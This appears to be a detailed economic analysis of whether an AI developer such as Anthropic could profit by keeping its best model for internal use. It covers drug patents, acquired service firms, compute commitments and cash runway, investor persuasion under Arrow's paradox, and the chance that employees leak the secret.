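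The claim about tax returns is modest enough to be believable, and the saving would be worth a lot. Suppose an accounting firm's profit is 10% of its revenue and it spends 40% of revenue on preparing returns. Cutting that cost by 30% would save 12% of revenue and more than double the profit. To benefit, the firm would have to employ fewer people or take on more clients, and the gain would last only until competitors with similar tools lowered their fees.

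Thrive's firms don't have exclusive use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also sells them to other accountants, so competitors can get similar tools. Thrive's firms do get OpenAI's engineers and attention, which may matter more than the model. The partnership can therefore show whether an AI company can earn from owning part of a business, but not whether the business would earn more if OpenAI withheld the model from competitors.

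Isomorphic's partnerships are a closer example of profiting from internal use, because Isomorphic keeps its system to itself. Under a deal announced in November 2026, the drug company MSD supplies what Robinson (2026) calls proprietary data on cancer, and Isomorphic designs the molecules. MSD then develops and sells any drug that results. Isomorphic gets an upfront payment, further payments if the work reaches agreed milestones, and royalties on sales.

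Isomorphic's deal with MSD spares it the cost of late trials and a sales force, but MSD will keep most of the revenue, and only the first payment arrives soon. Fortune (2025) reported that Isomorphic also intends to license drugs it designs for itself to others once they have been through early trials.

Some ventures that resemble these partnerships are a way of selling access to the model. In July 2026 Anthropic and the investment firms Blackstone and H&F launched Ode, whose engineers help large businesses adopt Anthropic's models, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Anthropic, Blackstone and H&F Launch Ode, AI Services Company* (2026). Ode's clients run the models themselves, so Ode needs Anthropic to keep selling access to them.

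### Drug development takes longer than any lead

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. Phase 3 is the last and usually the largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. If an AI company had started that trial with a six-month capability lead, the lead would have run out in March 2027, at least two and a half years before the expected approval.

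Insilico was already near the end of the process. Mithril's treatment is near the start and could enter human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, thinks new AI models could cut the whole process from 12 years to seven or eight. At that pace, a drug started in early 2027 would reach patients in 2034 or 2035.

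Most of what remains in developing a drug is waiting for trial results. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, has said that AI can't shorten clinical trials, Dataconomy reports. A trial that measures patients' breathing after a year of treatment, for example, has to treat them for a year. AI can speed up the paperwork around trials. At the drug company Enveda, Claude drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that usually takes about three months.

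Patents can still make a short lead matter a great deal in this industry. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. If the company designs a molecule during its lead and files in mid-2027, the patent runs until 2047. That leaves about 13 years of protected sales after a launch in 2034, even though every rival has had an equally good model since 2027. US law also protects biological drugs, such as antibodies, from close copies for 12 years after approval, whatever happens to the patent.

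Suppose the model designs 20 promising drugs during those six months. Narasimhan also thinks that better safety predictions could raise the success rate of new drugs from 8% to 16%, so about three of the 20 might reach the market. Suppose each of those earns $1 billion a year for ten years, starting after seven years of development. At a discount rate of 10% a year, each successful drug is worth about $3.2 billion when work begins, and the 20 candidates together are worth about $10 billion before subtracting the cost of trials. If development took 12 years, each success would be worth only about $2 billion.

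The calculation assumes more patent protection than the company might get. A patent on a molecule doesn't cover every way of treating the disease, so a rival whose model catches up four months later can look for a different molecule that works on the same protein. The company might also have trouble getting the patent. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that an inventor has to be human, so the company would need a person who contributed enough to the design to count as an inventor. That would be harder to show if the model did nearly all the work than if the company's chemists used it as a tool.

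Still, patents are the best answer to the objection that a lead of a few months is too short to be worth protecting. They also give the company a reason not to sell access to the model to drug companies, which could use it to find the same molecule and file for the patent first. This reason applies only to customers who design drugs.

### Software ships quickly and rivals copy it quickly

A software product can reach customers within weeks, while the lead still exists. If the company has a four-month lead and needs six weeks to build and launch an accounting program, it has about 11 weeks in which nobody else can make an equally good one. After that, a rival can study the program and have its own model write something similar, since copyright protects the code but not what the program does.

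Coding tools show that an early start may be worth little. When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, programmers were already using Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. About a year later, the three tools had roughly equal shares and together held more than 70% of the market, according to CB Insights figures in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Claude Code gained its share even though its rivals had a head start of much more than 11 weeks, and a newer product could take share from Anthropic in the same way.

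In Big Technology, Kantrowitz gives a reason why an AI company's software could do better than this. Established software companies have old products to maintain and organisations that resist change, so they might fail to copy a product even when they can buy a model that would write it. That would help an AI company compete with established companies, but not with another AI company or a start-up using an open model.

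Service firms like those Thrive buys fall somewhere in between. They come with paying clients, and clients are often slow to leave an accountant who knows their affairs. Such firms also hold permissions that a model can't supply. Most US states, for instance, require licensed accountants to own the majority of any firm that signs audits, so an AI company couldn't buy one outright.

| Business | When it brings in money | What lasts after rivals match the model |
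|---|---|---|
| Software product | Within weeks | Customers who find it troublesome to switch |
| Accounting or IT firm | At once, with savings after some months | Client relationships, licences, records |
| New drug | After seven years or more, apart from early payments by partners | Patents, trial results, approval |

None of the three kinds of business offers both quick money and lasting protection, but an AI company could own some of each. Income from service firms might support it while its drugs were in development, though the number of firms it would need makes this difficult.

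### How many businesses would replace Anthropic's sales

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, it kept about 85% of its revenue after paying for the computing that served customers. If that share held in the third quarter, it had about $14.5 billion left for research and everything else. The businesses' profits would have to match that sum, since the parent company can't use revenue that they spend on wages and rent.

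Shield, the IT arm of Thrive Holdings, is an example of such a business. It buys stakes in small and medium-sized IT firms and automates their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026). Its annual revenue passed $100 million in 2025 (Business Wire, 2026). If automation raised the profit of a business that size to 20% of revenue, it would earn $5 million a quarter, and Anthropic would need about 2,900 such businesses.

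| Annual revenue of each business | Profit as a share of revenue | Profit per quarter | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | $5 million | 2,900 |
| $100 million | 40% | $10 million | 1,450 |
| $1 billion | 20% | $50 million | 290 |
| $10 billion | 20% | $500 million | 29 |

Buying all 2,900 businesses would cost $290 billion if each made a profit of 10% of revenue before automation and sold for ten times its yearly profit, or $100 million. The sellers would already have been making half of the profit that the businesses earned after automation, and the company would have paid full price for that half. Only the other half would come from the model. At ten purchases a month, buying all the businesses would take 24 years.

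A few very large businesses would be easier to manage, but few are for sale, and successes on that scale are rare. MSD's cancer drug Keytruda was the world's best-selling medicine in 2024, with sales of $29.5 billion. Matching Anthropic's third-quarter sales would take more than two such drugs. The 20 drugs in the example above, worth about $10 billion in total, would be worth less than what Anthropic kept from three months of sales to customers.

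The figures assume that AI only makes existing businesses more profitable. A much better model might create a product that nobody sells today, and one such product could be a larger business than any of these. People who expect models to become far more capable than human experts have good reason to think this possible. But a company couldn't count on that income when planning how to pay for next year's computing.

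### Competing with customers

Any AI company that starts a business while still selling its model will compete with some of its customers. This first caused serious trouble in the market for coding tools. In spring 2025, OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access. Anthropic's chief science officer said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

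Brookings suspects a second motive, since Anthropic was then trying to sell Claude Code to the same programmers. Later events favour the official explanation. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July 2025. Cognition announced that Windsurf once again had full access to the latest Claude models, even though Windsurf still competed with Claude Code. Whatever the motive, Windsurf's customers had lost at short notice a tool they relied on.

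Anthropic has also cut off direct rivals. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

Anthropic's terms would allow it to go much further. They forbid customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", while the Google and OpenAI rules that Brookings quotes cover only competing models. So whenever Anthropic enters a new industry, it gains the right to cut off more of its customers. If it opened a tax-preparation business, an accounting-software company that uses Claude could be in breach without having changed anything.

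Customers can leave before that happens. Suppose an AI company sells $1 billion a year of access to accounting firms and keeps 85% of it after computing costs. It then opens an accounting subsidiary that earns $200 million a year. If customers who account for more than about 24% of the sales switch to another supplier, the company is worse off than before. To come out ahead, it needs either a very profitable subsidiary or customers who have no other supplier.

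For now, competitors that one AI company refuses to supply can use another model. Brookings points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similarly good coding models in early 2026, and that start-ups were already using cheap open models from China. Because the three American companies are all moving into the same business software, they might all refuse to supply their competitors, but they couldn't withdraw the open models.

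This may matter next in the drug industry. Anthropic has partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, including the large drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, which uses Claude to analyse confidential data and plan trials. A drug company might hesitate to share such data with a supplier that was developing its own drugs. eMarketer's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* calls Anthropic a possible threat to drug makers, but notes that its executives spoke of focusing on neglected diseases. That focus avoids competing with customers, but it also keeps Anthropic out of the more profitable markets.

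Brookings expects US antitrust law to do little about this. The Supreme Court has held that refusing to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal, even for a monopolist. The Court did uphold a verdict against a monopolist in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where the owner of three ski mountains had ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. An AI company that stopped profitable sales in order to favour its own subsidiaries would be acting somewhat similarly, but the Court has since described that case as close to the limit of antitrust liability. Anthropic, with about 40% of the business market at the end of 2025, would probably not count as a monopolist anyway.

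Brookings favours a rule, proposed by Vanderbilt University researchers, against unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. This would need a new law, which Brookings thought unlikely in March 2026. The rule might be harder on a company that sold to most accountants and refused a few than on one that sold to nobody, since a company with no customers can't treat one customer worse than another. To stop companies from withholding a model entirely, a government would probably have to require them to sell it, which is a much more drastic step.

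### Whether a subsidiary would give the model away

A company that wants to keep a model secret has to worry about how its businesses look from outside. If ten people release 40 polished software products in a year, competitors will wonder how they did it.

Outsiders might not work out that a subsidiary is using a secret model, because its results could have other explanations. It may have used contractors, or it may be very good at using models that anyone can buy. Mithril, with one employee running two drug programmes and 11 laboratories, would have looked impossible a few years ago, but it needed no secret model. As public models improve, more businesses will achieve remarkable results without a secret one.

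Suppose competitors think there is a 5% chance that an AI company has a much better model than it has announced. If one of the company's subsidiaries then gets results that are ten times as likely with such a model as without it, competitors should raise their estimate to about 34%. If a second subsidiary in an unrelated industry does equally well, they should raise it to about 84%. But if public models explain the results almost as well, so that a secret model makes them only twice as likely, the first subsidiary should raise the estimate to less than 10%.

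The company therefore reveals more with each additional business, and it would need a great many businesses to replace its sales. It could put them under different names and owners, but would then lose the benefit of its reputation.

Drugs are easier to keep secret than software. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so a molecule designed during a six-month lead stays secret until well after the lead has ended. A software product is public as soon as it launches, although it shows only what the model can produce, not how the company trained it.

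Some acquisitions have become public faster than others. Anthropic disclosed its purchase of Mithril about three months after making it, which is most of a four-month lead. Reporters learned of the Coefficient Bio deal from their sources, even though Coefficient had been working in secret. Isomorphic published its system's accuracy figures nine months before it raised $5 billion. A subsidiary that seeks investors or partners on that scale has to show them some of what its system can do.

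A company with enough money of its own could avoid that, and could also hold its subsidiaries back so that they looked merely well run. It might delay products, or charge ordinary prices and let rivals assume its costs were ordinary too. A large private company can fairly easily hide high profits earned at ordinary prices. Holding back output is more costly, because the company kept the model to itself to get that extra output.

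## Whether the computing could be paid for without customers

A company that stopped selling its models would still have to pay for the chips it had ordered. Anthropic is the best example, because it published its accounts and many of its contracts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It has not announced any plan to stop selling its models, but its accounts show how much money a company of its size would need if it did.

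### What Anthropic earns and spends

In 2025 Anthropic's sales didn't cover its compute costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $1.16 billion in the first half. In the third quarter it took in $1.4 billion and spent about $2.0 billion on compute. In the fourth quarter it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute.

Sales overtook compute spending in 2026. The table's figures come from the prospectus and its first amendment, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, so it excludes changes in the value of the company's notes.

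| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on two costs. It rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and it recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge used no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

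Compute for the first half of the year came to $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Herrera and Kahn put research computing alone at $9.7 billion, but that figure probably includes other research costs such as salaries. If serving customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.945 billion, research took about $6.5 billion, or 73% of the compute bill, compared with the four-fifths that Herrera and Kahn's figures imply.

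### What it has promised to pay

By the start of November, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and the infrastructure around it. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) gives the same total in round numbers. An amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

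Most of this isn't debt yet, because Anthropic pays as its suppliers deliver the capacity. The total leaves out some deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to its filing. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion in total, so it had spent very little of its investors' money.

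When Anthropic set the price for its share sale, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported proceeds of $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the proceeds to $91.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Together with the September cash, this comes to $249.5 billion before the banks' fees.

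The September cash plus $81.3 billion would have covered 24% of the $895.4 billion, and the final amounts cover 28% of the $900.9 billion. But these percentages are a poor measure of how long the company could last, because half of the payments are due after 2030.

### How long the money would last

If Anthropic had sold nothing after 30 September 2026 and had paid every supplier on schedule, it would also have had to pay wages and other costs. Cash costs other than compute were about $5.7 billion in the first half of 2026, judging by the adjusted operating income that Tully reports. $12 billion a year is therefore a fair assumption, though perhaps low, since these costs rose in the third quarter.

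In the first 12 months the company would spend $82.7 billion and have $166.8 billion left. Over the following 39 months, to the end of 2030, the schedule requires another $380.9 billion, or about $9.8 billion a month. Other costs would bring the total to $10.8 billion a month. At that rate, the company would run out of money 15 and a half months into this period, in January 2029.

Without the share sale, it would have run out in February 2028. The November sale therefore bought about 11 months.

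The January date assumes that payments stay level from late 2027 to the end of 2030. They will more likely rise as new data centres open. If they rise steadily, the money lasts until about the end of April 2029. Anthropic also has $14.8 billion of unused credit, which would add a month or so if lenders would still lend to a company with no revenue. Interest on its cash would add another month or so.

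The company would be in trouble well before its cash ran out. US accounting rules require a company to disclose serious doubt about whether it can pay its bills over the coming year, so the shortage would become public around the start of 2028.

To reach the end of 2030 without customers, Anthropic would need to earn about $60 billion a year from internal use. That is about one and a half times what Jane Street earned from trading in 2025, its record year. It is also about what Anthropic earns from customers in a year, at its third-quarter pace, after paying for the compute that serves them. Internal use would therefore have to replace nearly all of today's sales at once, and any delay would increase the amount Anthropic had to earn in the remaining years.

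Anthropic is relying on customers to pay for its computing. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected. To meet its commitments, the company says in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

### Which contracts the company could escape

Anthropic has promised its three largest cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean sets out the terms.

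| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

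Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site. Anthropic could cancel at most that amount, because it doesn't control whether a supplier finds finance. Cancelling would also save little at first, since only $4.3 billion of it falls due in the first 12 months. If Anthropic could cancel all $213.8 billion, and the later payments were spread over time like those in the other contracts, the money would last until June 2029, about five months longer.

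Tully reaches a similar conclusion from a narrower set of contracts, seven deals worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value.

Suppliers sometimes deliver late, which delays the payments. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was behind schedule. Late deliveries would save cash, but they would also leave a company that relied entirely on internal research without the chips it needed.

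Anthropic could also ask for more time to pay. Its spending commitment makes up about 19% of the revenue that Amazon's cloud business has under contract, so Amazon might prefer late payment to Anthropic's bankruptcy. But a supplier could ask for something in return. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI themselves, and they might most want the model that Anthropic was withholding.

### Reselling the compute

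A company could rent out its chips under full withholding, because that doesn't involve selling access to its model. Whether Anthropic may sublet its capacity depends on each contract. An AI developer can evidently find a buyer for its chips, even among its competitors. SpaceX, which also builds AI models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini.

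Anthropic currently pays significantly more for short-notice compute than for compute under long contracts, so it could perhaps resell its long-term capacity at a profit. The calculation below assumes that resale only recovers its costs.

| What the company does after it stops selling | Money runs out |
|---|---|
| Keeps all its capacity | January 2029 |
| Resells the 27% that used to serve customers | August 2029 |
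| Resells half | August 2030 |

Reselling half the contracted capacity makes more difference than it appears to in the table. It cuts the income needed to reach the end of 2030 from about $60 billion a year to about $6.4 billion, which a successful trading business might earn. The company would not have to shrink its research, because the half it kept would cover the current level. That half costs about $35 billion for the next year, while research costs about $29 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, assuming it still takes 73% of compute as it did in the first half of the year.

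Renting out the chips offers the best financial case for full withholding at a company like Anthropic, but it has two large problems. The obvious renters are OpenAI, Google and other developers, who would use the chips to serve the customers that Anthropic had abandoned and to train models that catch up with its own. This would erode the lead that withholding was meant to protect.

The resale price could also collapse. Putting tens of billions of dollars of capacity on the market at once would lower it, and a general loss of faith in AI would lower it further. That loss of faith would also make investors less willing to help, just as the company was earning less from its spare chips. If the company resold half its capacity at half the price it had paid, its money would run out in August 2029, a year earlier than if it resold at full price.

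### A cheaper company would last longer

Anthropic made its huge computing commitments to serve the customers it expected to have. Its position therefore shows the cost of switching to internal use alone, which is higher than the cost of planning for internal use from the start.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's business generated $3.45 billion in cash after paying for equipment. Without its revenue and the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers, it would have used about $10.4 billion in those six months. At that pace, $249.5 billion would last 12 years.

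So a company that stayed at Anthropic's early-2026 size could do research for a decade without customers if it first raised $249.5 billion. But Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% in the following quarter, and its rivals are expanding too. A developer that froze its spending in early 2026 would probably have lost its lead long before it ran out of money. Anthropic was also able to raise such a sum only after its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year.

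### Suppliers as lenders

Some of Anthropic's suppliers would help finance its purchases from them. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic could use the full amount while it had no customers, the notes would delay bankruptcy by about four months.

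The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At 9%, a note would grow by 56% over five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

Broadcom has some reason to back a company that withholds its model, because it sells the same chips whether they serve customers or run experiments. But it also wants to be repaid, and customers make that much more likely. Google has more direct protection because it can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends on how much capacity Anthropic takes, so Anthropic might still qualify for some of it if it kept buying chips but stopped selling to customers.

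### A rich parent

Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made $62 billion. In the survival calculation, Anthropic needs $83 billion in the first year and then about $129 billion a year. Alphabet's 2024 profit would have covered only the first year, and Meta's would not have covered any. Both companies have grown since, but they also have large data-centre bills. In October 2026 Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale to finance AI, so even a very profitable parent may need outside investors.

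A parent company can also earn money from a private model sooner than a separate AI laboratory could. If Meta uses a model to choose which advertisements to show, it can keep the model private, and better choices bring in money the same day. Meta already has the advertisers, users and data it needs. A separate laboratory that wanted to use its model in a drug company or an accounting firm would first have to build or buy the business, including its customers and data.

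Google has more to lose from withholding. It rents computing capacity to others, including Anthropic, which has promised it $121.3 billion, so it gives up rental income on any chips it keeps for its own research. It would also have to run its search engine on a worse model than its competitors offered, and risk losing the users who bring in its advertising income. Google can probably afford to withhold fully for longer than any laboratory that depends on customers, but it may not want to.

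### Patient private investors

Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will fund a laboratory with no product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion.

That money would fund Anthropic for about 13 days if it had no customers. But Safe Superintelligence is far smaller and doesn't have Anthropic's contracts. If it spent $500 million a year, $3 billion would last six years.

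Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the money Safe Superintelligence had raised goes further than it seems, because larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers. He is right to compare research budgets rather than total budgets, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that the adjustment is too small to matter much. Serving customers took only 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026, and the $6.5 billion left for research in those six months was more than twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in its first year.

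A small laboratory can therefore afford to withhold its models, but they may not be the best. To build the best, it would need a method that gets much more from each chip than its rivals' methods do. If Sutskever has such a method, he can afford to withhold his models entirely, unlike Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that he has one.

### A government

A government could pay for a private model for its use in defence, intelligence or medicine, without needing a cash return. It could tolerate losses for as long as the legislature kept approving the money.

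The cost would be hard to hide, however. Congress gave the main US national intelligence programme $76.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Anthropic's compute payments for the next 12 months come to $70.7 billion, so a secret programme on that scale would nearly double that budget.

It is also doubtful whether a government-funded laboratory would be profiting from internal use. If officials used the model themselves, the laboratory would be selling access to one large customer, but if its staff used the model to design equipment that the government then bought, the income would come from internal use. A government that paid for everything would probably insist on running the model itself.

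### Why a secret is hard to sell to investors

Anthropic's investors have so far paid for growth they can see. They invested $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and another $117.6 billion in November. Mowshowitz notes that prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by about 4% on news that its growth had slowed in the third quarter, even though it still grew by more than 40% in those three months.

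Investors might also fund a company with no visible growth if it could convince them that it had something better. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why this is difficult. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they know it, and once they know it, they no longer need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's paradox.

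Patents solve the problem for many inventions, since an inventor can show a patented machine without losing the right to it. They protect AI models poorly, so an AI company has to rely on keeping its methods secret.

If the company can't show investors enough to convince them, they have to value it the same as companies that are bluffing. Suppose ten laboratories say they have a secret model, but only one does. That laboratory is worth $100 billion and the others are worth nothing. Investors who can't tell them apart will value each at $10 billion. The honest laboratory would then have to sell half of itself to raise $5 billion, compared with only 5% if it could prove its claim.

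Selling access is one way to avoid the paradox. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. Investors can see from this that the model is useful without learning how Anthropic made it. A company that uses its model only internally gives up both this evidence and the income.

### Ways to prove a claim without giving it away

Arrow was writing about buyers of information. The problem is easier with investors, because they buy a share of the earnings and so have to believe that the model works but don't need to know how.

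A company could prove its claim to investors in a confidential demonstration. The investors would choose hard tasks, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose proofs a program can check, and the company would run its model on its own machines and return the answers. The investors would briefly have access to the model, but the answers to a few tasks would give them far too little material for distillation.

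The company does reveal that such a model exists, so it keeps exclusivity but loses some secrecy. The loss may matter a good deal, because rivals who know that something is possible can put more money into finding it. Contracts can forbid investors to talk, but the few investors able to supply tens of billions of dollars tend to have stakes in several AI companies. Google and Microsoft, two of the seven partners that bought Anthropic shares in November, develop their own models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers like these may gain insights that "could inform their competitive strategies".

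A listed company faces another obstacle, because US rules generally forbid it from sharing important news with only some investors unless they agree to keep it confidential. It could persuade a dozen large funds under such agreements, but not the thousands of shareholders whose daily trades set its share price.

The company could rely more on an independent examiner to persuade investors. In METR's study of Anthropic, for example, METR published its conclusions while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. A similar report could be shown only to possible investors, who would learn how fast the company was progressing but not how it did so.

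Demonstrations and examiners can show only what a model is able to do. Investors also need to believe that the model will make money without customers, and much of the case against withholding it entirely is that it may not.

An audited record of trading profits would show investors that the model earns money, while revealing much less about how it works than a technical demonstration would. Renaissance Technologies convinced its investors this way for years without explaining its methods. Its best fund did so well that it stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and later traded only for people connected with the firm.

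This reply is weaker for an AI company. Even a very good trading strategy may need about a year to produce a convincing record, and the company's lead might not last that long. Investors would also remember how suddenly Situational Awareness's record collapsed. Renaissance, moreover, needed little capital compared with an AI developer. By the time trading profits were large enough to justify lending Anthropic $60 billion a year, they might be large enough to cover its costs without a loan.

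Safe Superintelligence raised a few billion dollars on reputation alone, so Arrow's paradox doesn't stop investors from risking that much on people they trust. But Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 was 30 times Safe Superintelligence's a year earlier, and no one has raised money on Anthropic's scale without sales.

### What founder control protects

Anthropic's founders could try full withholding even if public shareholders opposed it. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The suppliers' Class N shares have almost no votes. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities can't revoke.

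However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board could dismiss a chief executive who seemed to be leading the company into bankruptcy. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, so the founders would need the support of the trust or the employees.

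Anthropic's directors could cite the company's duty to its public purpose to defend withholding a dangerous model. That defense would be harder to make if they withheld the model so that the company could use it to trade shares.

This control matters most while the company still has cash. Shareholders who dislike the plan can sell their shares, but they can't ask Anthropic for their money back. Situational Awareness had no such protection from its lenders. Anthropic has $249.5 billion in cash and its founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, so they could probably ignore the stock market for a year or two.

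After that they would need new money, and the share price would matter again. At the November price of $83, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling about 600 million shares. If the price had fallen by three-quarters, it would have to sell 2.4 billion. The founders would keep 50.1% of the votes in either case, but they and all other shareholders, including staff, who are paid partly in shares, would own a smaller part of the company.

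Anthropic couldn't stop selling at once without breaking many of its customer contracts or paying to end them. As of June 2026, it had signed contracts worth about $10.8 billion for services it had yet to provide, and it has been encouraging large customers to sign fixed multi-year deals. The founders' votes wouldn't release it from those contracts, the minimum payments to Amazon, or Google's revenue targets.

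## What employees and outside inspectors would find out

The founders' voting control wouldn't stop employees from talking, either. A company that relied on internal use would need people to train, run and use its best model, and many of them would know things that rivals, reporters and officials wanted to know.

An employee who tells a reporter about the model ends the secrecy, but nobody can use or copy a model just from reading that it exists. A researcher who moves to a rival may take the method for training it, which threatens the company's exclusivity even if the researcher says nothing in public.

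### How long 500 people can keep a secret

Suppose 500 people know that the model exists, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given month. If they act independently, the chance that nobody talks for a month is 0.999^500, or about 61%. For 12 months it is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25%.

| People who know | Secret lasts 1 month | 4 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 89% |
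| 50 | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 500 | 61% | 14% | 0.25% |

Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If 500 people knew the secret, it would usually come out in less time than that.

The 500 employees don't act independently, because they have the same managers and many of the same worries. Suppose the company can't tell whether its staff are content or unhappy, and the two are equally likely. Each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of talking in a given month if the staff are content, and a 19 in 10,000 chance if they are unhappy. The average is still one in 1,000, but the secret now has a 27% chance of lasting a year, because contented staff would keep it that long more often than not. The chance of it lasting a single month rises only slightly, from 61% to 67%.

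A secret can also get out quickly when something upsets the people who share it all at once. If a frightening test result or an unpopular dismissal raised each person's chance of talking to 1% for one month, the chance of the secret lasting through that month would be less than 1%.

The calculation also assumes that one disclosure is enough to expose the secret, but outsiders might ignore a single anonymous claim. If they believed the story only when two people told it in the same month, the company would have a 32% chance of keeping the secret for a year. The 0.25% estimate is therefore probably too low, but even under more favorable assumptions, the company is more likely than not to lose its secret within a year.

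### The cost of telling fewer people

The company could improve its odds of keeping the model secret by telling only 50 people, but it would lose much of the model's benefit. In the research example, AI made the company's work 2.2 times as fast. If only 50 of 500 equally productive researchers could use the model, the company as a whole would work just 1.12 times as fast. The other 450 would also repeat experiments that the 50 had already run, and couldn't point out mistakes in the 50's work.

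A better arrangement is to let all 500 use the model but tell only 20 how the company trained it. The model's existence would probably leak, but at the same one in 1,000 rate, the training method would have a 79% chance of staying out of the news for a year. Resignations are a bigger threat to the method's secrecy. If each of the 20 has a 5% chance of joining a rival within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

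The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and the public learned about the bomb only in August 1945. By then, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of it.

AI researchers change employers openly and often. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years doing pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Nothing suggests that he misused either company's secrets, but anyone with that career knows which ideas worked and which failed at two of the leading laboratories.

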